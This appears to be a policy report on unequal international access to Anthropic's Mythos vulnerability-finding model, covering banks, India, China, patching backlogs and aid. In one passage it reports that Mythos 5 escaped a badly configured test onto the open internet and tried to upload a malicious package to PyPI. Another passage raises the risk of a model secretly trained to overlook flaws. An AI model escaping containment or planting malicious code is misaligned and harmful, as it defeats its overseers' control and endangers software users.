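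Britain's government learned about Mythos long before British banks could use it. The AI Security Institute tested the model in April, but the Financial Times' list of countries that gained access in June did not include Britain. The list may be incomplete, and it is unclear when the first British bank gained access.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. At his request, Anthropic told the board what Mythos had been finding. On the day of Buch's letter, Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank of England would not issue "edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about the system's vulnerabilities. The Bank has long given British lenders firm advice on cyber defence without setting public deadlines.

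Japan concentrated on its biggest banks. Reuters reported in mid-May that the three largest were expected to get Mythos in about two weeks, and Japan was on the Financial Times' list in June. If these banks got access on schedule, they were about four months ahead of euro area banks. Most euro area countries are also American allies, so alliance alone does not explain which countries got access first.

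On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call on the threat from AI. At the time, the US export order still barred citizens of the other four countries from Mythos 5. Buch refers euro area banks to the call and to official advice from Singapore, Canada, Australia and Britain. In the British advice, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Governments can spread such advice to any country at almost no cost, but it helps only organisations with the staff to follow it.

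### How much stronger the defences have to be

Allies cannot stop American organisations from becoming harder to attack, and would not want to. They can do little about how easily attackers switch to other targets. Their policies mostly address the fourth test for displacement, which is whether organisations without access remain easy to attack.

In the earlier two-country example, a target in country B is worth 100, attacks succeed 25% of the time and an attempt costs 13. Attackers lose money in B only when the success rate falls below 13%. A policy that lowers it to 15% prevents many break-ins, but attackers driven out of A can still profit in B. Once AI cuts the cost of an attempt in B to 7, the success rate has to fall below 7%, so delay makes attackers harder to deter even if B's own systems do not get worse.

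### What access would add

Euro area banks already benefit from American repairs to shared software. With access to the model, they could also search for flaws in their private code and in software from European suppliers that do not have the model.

Even banks without Mythos might benefit if some banks in every country have it and nobody publishes their names. Attackers could not tell which banks are protected, just as thieves cannot tell which cars have a hidden Lojack transmitter. This works only if enough banks have Mythos for attackers to notice that their attacks fail more often.

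The main objection is that many banks already know about more flaws than they can fix. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The results appeared less than three weeks after the banks' plans were due, so they cannot show whether the plans helped. They also do not show that European banks are weaker than American ones, because American supervisors use different standards.

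Suppose a bank can test and install 40 fixes a month, and its suppliers publish 40. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they start publishing 60 a month, the bank will have 120 fixes waiting after six months. If it also searches its own code with Mythos and finds 15 flaws a month that need repair, it will have 210 waiting. These numbers are invented, but the ESRB expects this kind of overload. The bank should usually install its suppliers' fixes first, because attackers can learn about flaws from published fixes. A flaw in its private code is less urgent as long as no attacker has found it.

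Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. IEP@BU's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* raises this danger while calling for checks on banks across Europe. If each member had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be 18% with 200 members and 33% with 400. Such a leak would be less serious than the theft of the model itself, because members use Mythos on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, and Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices the misuse.

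The model could also cause accidents. According to BDM, Anthropic disclosed in September that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during one badly configured test and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. A bank would have to keep the model away from its live payment systems while testing.

The EU has some bargaining power because the AI Act applies to foreign developers once they put a model on the EU market or people use its output there. The ESRB suggests that enforcing the act could help with access. But the act gives the EU more influence over products that Anthropic wants to sell in Europe than over a model it prefers to withhold, and no European agreement with Anthropic can prevent another US export order. If only America's allies gain access, attackers can still shift to targets in countries outside its alliances.

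### Sharing findings without sharing the model

If American banks agreed to the ECB's request, others would get some of the AI's benefit without having access to it themselves. By late May, Glasswing members were free to share their findings outside the project.

Whoever finds a flaw in shared software should report it to the software's maker, as usual. The details of a flaw in an American bank's own code are of little use to a bank in Milan, but the American bank could still describe the type of mistake, such as a payment system that accepts messages from an old internal program without checking them. Engineers in Milan could then look for the same mistake with a weaker model or by hand. The American bank could also share practical lessons, such as how many false alarms to expect and how many people it takes to deal with them.

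Early warnings are risky because each person who knows about an unfixed flaw could leak it. A bank may also be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to competitors. But American banks have more reason to help than the hospitals in the chip-card comparison, since they trade with European banks every day and would share the losses from a failure in the payment system. The ECB also supervises some of their European units, so it can ask them directly. It is unclear whether the American banks agreed to help.

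### Faster patching

Of the four policies, pressure from supervisors addresses the most kinds of attack. Besides patching, Buch recommends a second login step, up-to-date lists of equipment and software, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. A second login step, for example, stops attackers who guess passwords, as those in the firewall campaign did. None of these measures depends on Anthropic or the US government.

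The October deadline required banks only to write down what they intended to do. That is weaker than CISA's approach, which sets American agencies a date for repairing each flaw known to have been exploited. The ECB's teams will follow each bank's progress, and the ECB has promised to compare the plans and tell all the banks what it learns. The effect will depend on how firmly supervisors press banks to carry out their plans.

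Faster patching can itself cause disruption. Banks test a fix before they install it because a faulty one can stop payments. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites an estimate that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, a bank may have to choose between installing the fix without proper testing and remaining exposed while it tests. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* reports that the Bank of England warned in July that more frequent patching increases the risk of disruption if firms manage it badly.

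Small banks have the most trouble. They often rely on outside companies to run their systems and cannot install fixes until those companies act. Many security costs are also fixed, so they take a larger share of a small bank's budget. Buch's letter went only to the banks that the ECB supervises directly, while national authorities oversee most of the smaller ones. If only the large banks improve, attackers could shift to small ones within the euro area, and the victims would be the same kinds of institution as in the ESRB's first scenario.

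### European models

The French company Mistral is the only prominent AI developer based in the EU, according to the ESRB. In May it was in talks with European banks about a model for finding vulnerabilities, and BNP Paribas was publicly working with it on an alternative to Mythos. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, presented the project as a matter of technological sovereignty. The June export order strengthened his case by reviving a European debate about an American "kill switch".

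A European model would protect banks from suddenly losing access. OpenAI's models offer only partial protection, because the US government can restrict them too.

In late May, Mistral's model was under development and had no release date. If criminals get comparable tools at about the same time as it is released, it cannot give European banks the head start that American banks had. A model much weaker than Mythos would miss some of the flaws that attackers later find. Mistral would also have to decide whom to exclude. It has released the weights of many of its earlier models, and if it did the same with this one, criminals could download it too.

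A bank can reduce these risks by using whichever approved model is best at the time and keeping its own records of flaws, tests and repairs. If it loses access to a model, it still has those records. This is cheaper than waiting for a European equivalent, but it requires engineers who can work with several systems.

### Data that supervisors already have

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report serious cyber incidents. Supervisors could use these reports for the fifth test by comparing each country's banks with their own record before April 2026. The reporting rules are the same across the EU, which removes one problem with comparing countries.

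Supervisors could check whether break-ins through software flaws rose faster at banks without Mythos than at banks in the same country that had it. Anthropic would have to tell supervisors confidentially which banks had access. Serious incidents at banks are rare, so a modest effect could go unnoticed, but a large shift towards banks without Mythos should be visible.

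## States outside the US alliance network: exposure and options

Attackers who give up on well-defended American targets need easier ones. Some of the easiest are in countries outside the US alliance network, but this group also includes China, which has strong AI models of its own, and India, which got a small part of the access it wanted to restricted security AI.

### What makes a country less defended

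A shortage of staff is the most basic cause of weak security. Employers worldwide lacked about five million security specialists in 2024, with the largest gap in Asia and the Pacific, according to estimates cited by the Romanian site itmania.ro. A ministry in a poor country competes for these people with banks and foreign employers that can pay several times as much.

Purchasing makes the problem worse. A government may hire the cheapest contractor to build a tax system under a contract that ends on delivery. When someone finds a flaw three years later, nobody has a duty to fix it. Other equipment comes to depend on the old system, so replacing it gets harder every year, and the few specialists spend their time keeping it running.

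The best-known comparison of countries is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A country can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas: laws, technical bodies such as emergency response teams, national organisation, training and cooperation. In the 2024 edition, 46 countries reached the top tier by scoring at least 95, including Ghana, Kenya, Bangladesh and India, but not Canada, Switzerland or China.

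This ranking looks odd because the index measures what governments have set up, partly from their own answers to a questionnaire, rather than how often attackers get in. Ghana earned its place with a 2020 law that created a national cybersecurity authority, which licenses security companies and requires operators of critical systems to report attacks quickly. The law does not make an unpatched server in an Accra hospital any harder to break into, but the reports could one day help show whether attacks on Ghana have risen.

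### Costa Rica's emergency of 2022

In April 2022 the Russian-speaking ransomware gang Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry. The ministry switched off its tax and customs systems, and importers went back to paper forms. Other public bodies were soon affected too. Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and the government refused to pay. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. Three weeks later another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service, which had to shut down its digital records and postpone thousands of appointments.

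Nobody knows for certain why Conti chose Costa Rica. The gang said it wanted money. Analysts at the American security company AdvIntel, who followed the gang's internal messages, concluded that it was about to break up and wanted publicity while its members moved to other gangs. Conti had publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and victims feared that paying it would breach sanctions. Costa Rica's outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado, suspected an attempt to destabilise the country during a change of government.

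None of these explanations involves better defences in the United States. The FBI estimated that Conti had more than 1,000 victims by January 2022, many of them American, so the gang was not short of targets there.

Weak defences made the attack on Costa Rica easier. According to AdvIntel, Conti got in with a stolen password for the ministry's remote-access system and spread through the network within days. A second login step might have prevented this, but a model that finds software flaws would not have. The attack would have been hard to predict from the index, whose 2020 edition ranked Costa Rica 76th, well inside the upper half of countries.

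Costa Rica belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual-defence pact that includes the United States, so it is not strictly outside the US alliance network. But an alliance improves a ministry's computer security only if it brings money, staff or tools, and most of that help reached Costa Rica after the attack.

### The complaint about who was left out

Rest of World's *Anthropic's Mythos and the global cybersecurity gap* (2026) reports that most governments and central banks had no access to Mythos Preview, and so depended on a few American companies to secure their systems. Chandramouli Dorai, who works for the Indian software company Zoho, told the magazine that the restriction shut out the organisations that needed the model most. He added that a break-in at a hospital or small business spreads to its customers and suppliers. Anthropic shared responsibility for the exclusions with the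 White House, which in spring 2026 blocked a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to itmania.ro.

In the same article, Nick Srnicek of King's College London expects widely used software, much of it American, to get fixes quickly. He expects less common programs to lag behind, including those that governments choose in order to depend less on the United States. *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, Developments Today's summary of the article, concludes that there is also a gap between software with close ties to American technology companies and software without them.

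A ministry that replaces Microsoft's products with local software gains independence but loses the security fixes Microsoft made with Mythos. Unless the local developer has comparable tools, the ministry may become easier to attack.

Neglected local software can also hurt people far away. In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program little known outside Ukraine. The code spread through the networks of international companies with offices there and halted work at the Danish shipping company Maersk. The US government later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

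### India's seven months of asking

India has no defence treaty with the United States, but it had strong reasons to want Mythos. Its Unified Payments Interface handles more than 18 billion transactions a month, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026). Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model of this kind could exploit Aadhaar, the national identity system, even if it had no catastrophic flaw. He said the model could combine middling flaws in Aadhaar and in the systems through which people share their financial data. Indian institutions wrote much of this code themselves, so repairs made in the United States would not fix it.

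Indian payment companies were the first to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. By mid-April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm had all pressed to test their own systems with it (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). The Indian government said it would not plead for individual companies and concentrated on critical infrastructure. It also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, because officials thought banks and telecom companies should not run sensitive systems on foreign computers (Outlook Business, *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, 2026).

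Fewer than ten Indian organisations, from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, got access to Anthropic's Mythos in the June expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that they included both public and private bodies. The government had asked specifically for CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, to get access, but the agency was still waiting in July.

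| Date in 2026 | What India did | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Payment companies had asked to test their systems | No access |
| 26 April | CERT-In told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours | No access |
| 27 May | Software companies were testing banking and government programs | No announced access |
| 3–4 June | Government sought wider access, including for CERT-In | Fewer than ten organisations with access |
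| 13 July | CERT-In was practising with substitute models | CERT-In still negotiating |
| 3 November | CERT-In prepared to start slow, cautious tests | CERT-In had access |

Leaving India's big software exporters out of the June group was a poor choice if the aim was to protect as many people as possible. Infosys makes Finacle, a widely used banking program, and was already trying to patch it in May, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Fixes to Finacle would also reach banks in countries with no access to Mythos.

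By July, India's IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, was citing American export controls as an obstacle. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In had set up a "war room" where it used other AI models to test software for flaws. Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities but did not explain how they had measured this.

CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, got access to Claude Mythos about seven months after the model was announced and almost two months after the EU's agency, ENISA. It was in no hurry, and officials told the PTI news agency that "the cure should not be worse than the problem," according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Slow patching may hold India back more than late access, because most public-sector banks and ministries are far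 from able to meet CERT-In's 24-hour target for critical fixes, with or without Mythos.

### China builds its own

Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese companies, so China had little to negotiate. The Chinese security company 360 was already using AI to look for software flaws. In its announcements, 360 described AI as the "core engine of vulnerability discovery", according to a report by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich that Insurance Journal (2026) covered in April.

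On 24 June, during the American export order, the Chinese company 360 presented Tulongfeng, a tool it called a domestic answer to Mythos (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Tulongfeng combines several AI models with the company's two decades of security experience, and a second tool, Yitianzhen, automates defence. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). He also said the export limits had given the United States a strategic advantage (Resilience Media, 2026).

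Zhou had a commercial interest in his claims, and the figures are modest. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026), Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%, though it may not have checked the rest. Zhou put the gap with American models at 20 to 30%, which is as hard to interpret as India's estimate.

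China promotes open AI abroad, but its officials privately fear a closed American model that the country cannot get, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

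Mosk's early data showed no fall in the number of exploited flaws in Glasswing members' products after the launch. The number should have fallen if attackers had switched from targeting American software to targeting Chinese software. The evidence is weak, though, because attackers often enter Chinese organisations through American products, and public records of exploited flaws may miss attacks on Chinese products.

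### Would an attack on China hurt everyone?

S. Alex Yang of London Business School and Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California argue that Americans cannot make themselves safe by protecting only their own companies. In their commentary, *Alex Wang and Angela Huyue Zhang warn that Anthropic's Mythos model* (the headline misprints Yang's name), they imagine an attack that paralyses China's energy system. Factories would close, as they did in the COVID-19 lockdowns, other countries would run short of medicines and industrial parts, and prices would rise.

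Yang and Zhang draw a comparison to Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted the world economy although Iran was much the weaker side. An attacker needs one good opening, while a defender has to guard everything and needs budgets and approvals before changing anything. They conclude that fear of shared economic damage should lead the United States and China to negotiate.

The scenario requires an attack that causes lasting disruption. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but only for a few hours. A shutdown of that length in China would be expensive but soon forgotten abroad. Criminals also have no reason to wreck an economy they want to extort, so the scenario mostly involves war or a serious accident.

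The economic spillover argument gives rich countries less reason to help small countries than large ones, because a blackout in Malawi would not raise prices in Ohio. NotPetya is a better argument for helping small countries, since the damage spread through company networks and did not depend on the size of Ukraine's economy.

### Relying on a powerful supplier

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sets out two options for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI developer. They can align with the United States or China, or coordinate with one another.

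A country that aligns might offer an AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to its best models. Chatham House concedes that this has merit, since the next big advance in cyber AI will probably come from one of the two superpowers. But a deal to build data centres does little for a country's cyber defence, and no supplier guarantees access in a crisis. The American order cut off both allies and rivals nine days after Chatham House published this warning.

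*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a report from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, predicts that countries will move towards China because their governments have now seen Washington withhold American AI at will and will look for a supplier that cannot do this to them. Chinese companies already offer good open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt to local languages and needs.

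The first reactions only partly fit what Stimson would expect. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians around the world worrying about their dependence on American AI, which fits, but many of them wanted AI of their own. India began planning domestically controlled infrastructure, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar). Two days after the order, *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that India and France were also exploring closer cooperation on AI. Neither country turned to China for security AI, and India kept asking for Mythos until it got access.

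India is a poor test of the prediction, however, because it has a disputed border with China and a large software industry. A country with neither would find a Chinese model more attractive and an independent one much harder to build. Stimson's claim is most plausible for such countries, but Stimson gives no figures on how many have changed suppliers because of the order.

China may not be a dependable supplier either. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July to discuss restricting access to China's leading models. A country that has already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it but might not get later versions.

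### Coordination and regional response teams

Chatham House prefers the alternative of strengthening an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Members could then exchange warnings and send response teams across borders. They could also bargain as a group with AI companies, which want foreign customers' trust and would not benefit from a worldwide breakdown. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for governments to talk during a crisis.

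Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) also calls for a stronger collective voice for poorer countries. It cites India's AI summit in February 2026, which drew delegations from more than 100 countries.

Coordination did little to help states get Mythos in 2026. The EU, with 27 members and a large market, needed five months to obtain the model for one agency. A looser group that includes Kenya and Japan would have less to bargain with and more trouble agreeing on what to ask for. Its members also compete with each other, because a government offered early access has little reason to wait for the rest.

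Sharing help after an attack is a more realistic goal. In 2024, Southeast Asian countries opened a regional response centre in Singapore, through which their national teams exchange warnings and train together. This suits a region whose members range from Singapore, with plenty of specialists, to Laos, with few. But the centre mainly passes on information, and a ministry that has lost its servers needs people who can rebuild them.

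An incident response team that travels to the victim country can limit the damage and help the victim recover. This also makes attacks less profitable if victims who can restore their systems stop paying ransoms. But a team of 20 people can't handle attacks on ten countries in the same week, and cheap AI-assisted attacks could make that happen.

### Open-weight models for defenders

An open-weight model is attractive to a government that cannot rely on Washington because no company can withdraw it, and a ministry can run it on its own computers without sending secret code abroad. But it performs less well and requires skilled staff. The largest models also need servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though a government can rent them.

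The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, though nobody has clearly shown that one exists. Criminals will be able to download it as soon as states outside the US alliance network can.

Even so, a weaker model is more useful than one would expect from its gap with Mythos, because its value depends on whether it matches the attackers' tools. As an invented example, suppose Mythos would find 100 flaws in a national payment system, and engineers use an open model to find and fix 65 of them. A gang using the same open model might find 50 flaws, but 45 would already be fixed, leaving five to try. Only a gang with a tool as good as Mythos could find all 35 that the engineers missed. This is why CERT-In's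 exercise made sense before it had access to Mythos.

Defenders also have the advantage that they can give the model the full source code of their private systems, while an outsider often has to probe a running program from the internet. They lose this advantage if they find flaws and don't fix them, since a stolen list of those flaws would save an attacker most of the work.

Using a Chinese model adds the risk that its developer trained it to overlook certain flaws, and users would find such training very hard to detect. To reduce this risk, a government could have a model from another country check the same code.

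### Paying for patching and training

Costa Rica got substantial aid, but it came late. In March 2023, almost a year after the attack, the United States announced $25 million, about $5 per inhabitant, to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including a centre to monitor government networks. Giving the same amount to 50 countries would cost $1.25 billion, roughly an eighth of the damage attributed to NotPetya.

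Aid of this kind addresses the weaknesses that criminals used in Costa Rica. It can pay for two-step login, backups that attackers cannot reach, and staff who install updates. It works whichever AI model the attackers have. Training alone is less reliable because trained specialists often leave for better-paid jobs. Several ministries can share one well-paid team instead.

Donors have to keep helping for years because patching never ends. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, according to ThePrint, but credits mainly pay for running a model, and a clinic with old servers needs someone to replace them. The Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to the Stimson Center, so it may not spend much on protecting other countries.

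Stimson argues more broadly that restricting AI draws money and attention away from this work, but a government can limit access to Mythos and also pay for patching. The extra time those limits provide helps only if someone uses it to patch.

### The UN cybercrime treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th country ratifies it. Members must outlaw crimes such as breaking into computers, preserve electronic evidence for one another and maintain a 24-hour contact point. The treaty also provides for technical help to developing countries, which could be its most useful part for those with weaker defenses.

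The UN cybercrime treaty's main advantage over the older Convention on Cybercrime is its membership. Costa Rica had joined the older treaty by the time Conti attacked, but could not use it to demand evidence from Russian police because Russia never joined. Russia proposed the UN treaty and has signed it.

Signing a treaty does not guarantee that a government will cooperate, however. The study of denial-of-service attacks found no similar reduction in countries that had opted out of international cooperation under the older treaty. The UN treaty lets a government refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. The treaty therefore poses little threat to a gang that its own government tolerates.

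Human-rights groups and technology companies also warn that governments could use the treaty to pursue critics, and that its vague wording could expose security researchers to prosecution. If researchers in a less-defended country stop looking for flaws because they fear arrest, the treaty will make that country easier to attack.

### Withholding the model while sharing the fixes

The security case for keeping Mythos from rivals is strong. A Chinese state group has already misused an older Claude model, which supports Washington's fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence. Giving access only to approved users can still expose the model to others. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reached it through a contractor's systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ThePrint. Anthropic found no sign that its own systems were affected.

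The United States can restrict access to the model and still share the software fixes it helps produce. A Chinese power company that installs an American fix for software both countries use gets a safer system without getting a tool for attacking others.

Reporting a flaw to a Chinese software maker carries an extra risk, because the state could learn of it before most users have a fix. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their products within two days of learning of it. If Western products contain the same faulty code, the finder should get those fixed at the same time.

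Sharing fixes helps much less with private code. An American company can search India's Aadhaar identity system for flaws only if India hands over the code, and Aadhaar's engineers have nothing to install until someone writes a fix. India's wish to have the models hosted on its own soil shows how reluctant governments are to hand over code. For these systems, a country has three realistic choices: supervised direct access to the model, a trusted firm that runs the model on site, or a weaker model of its own.
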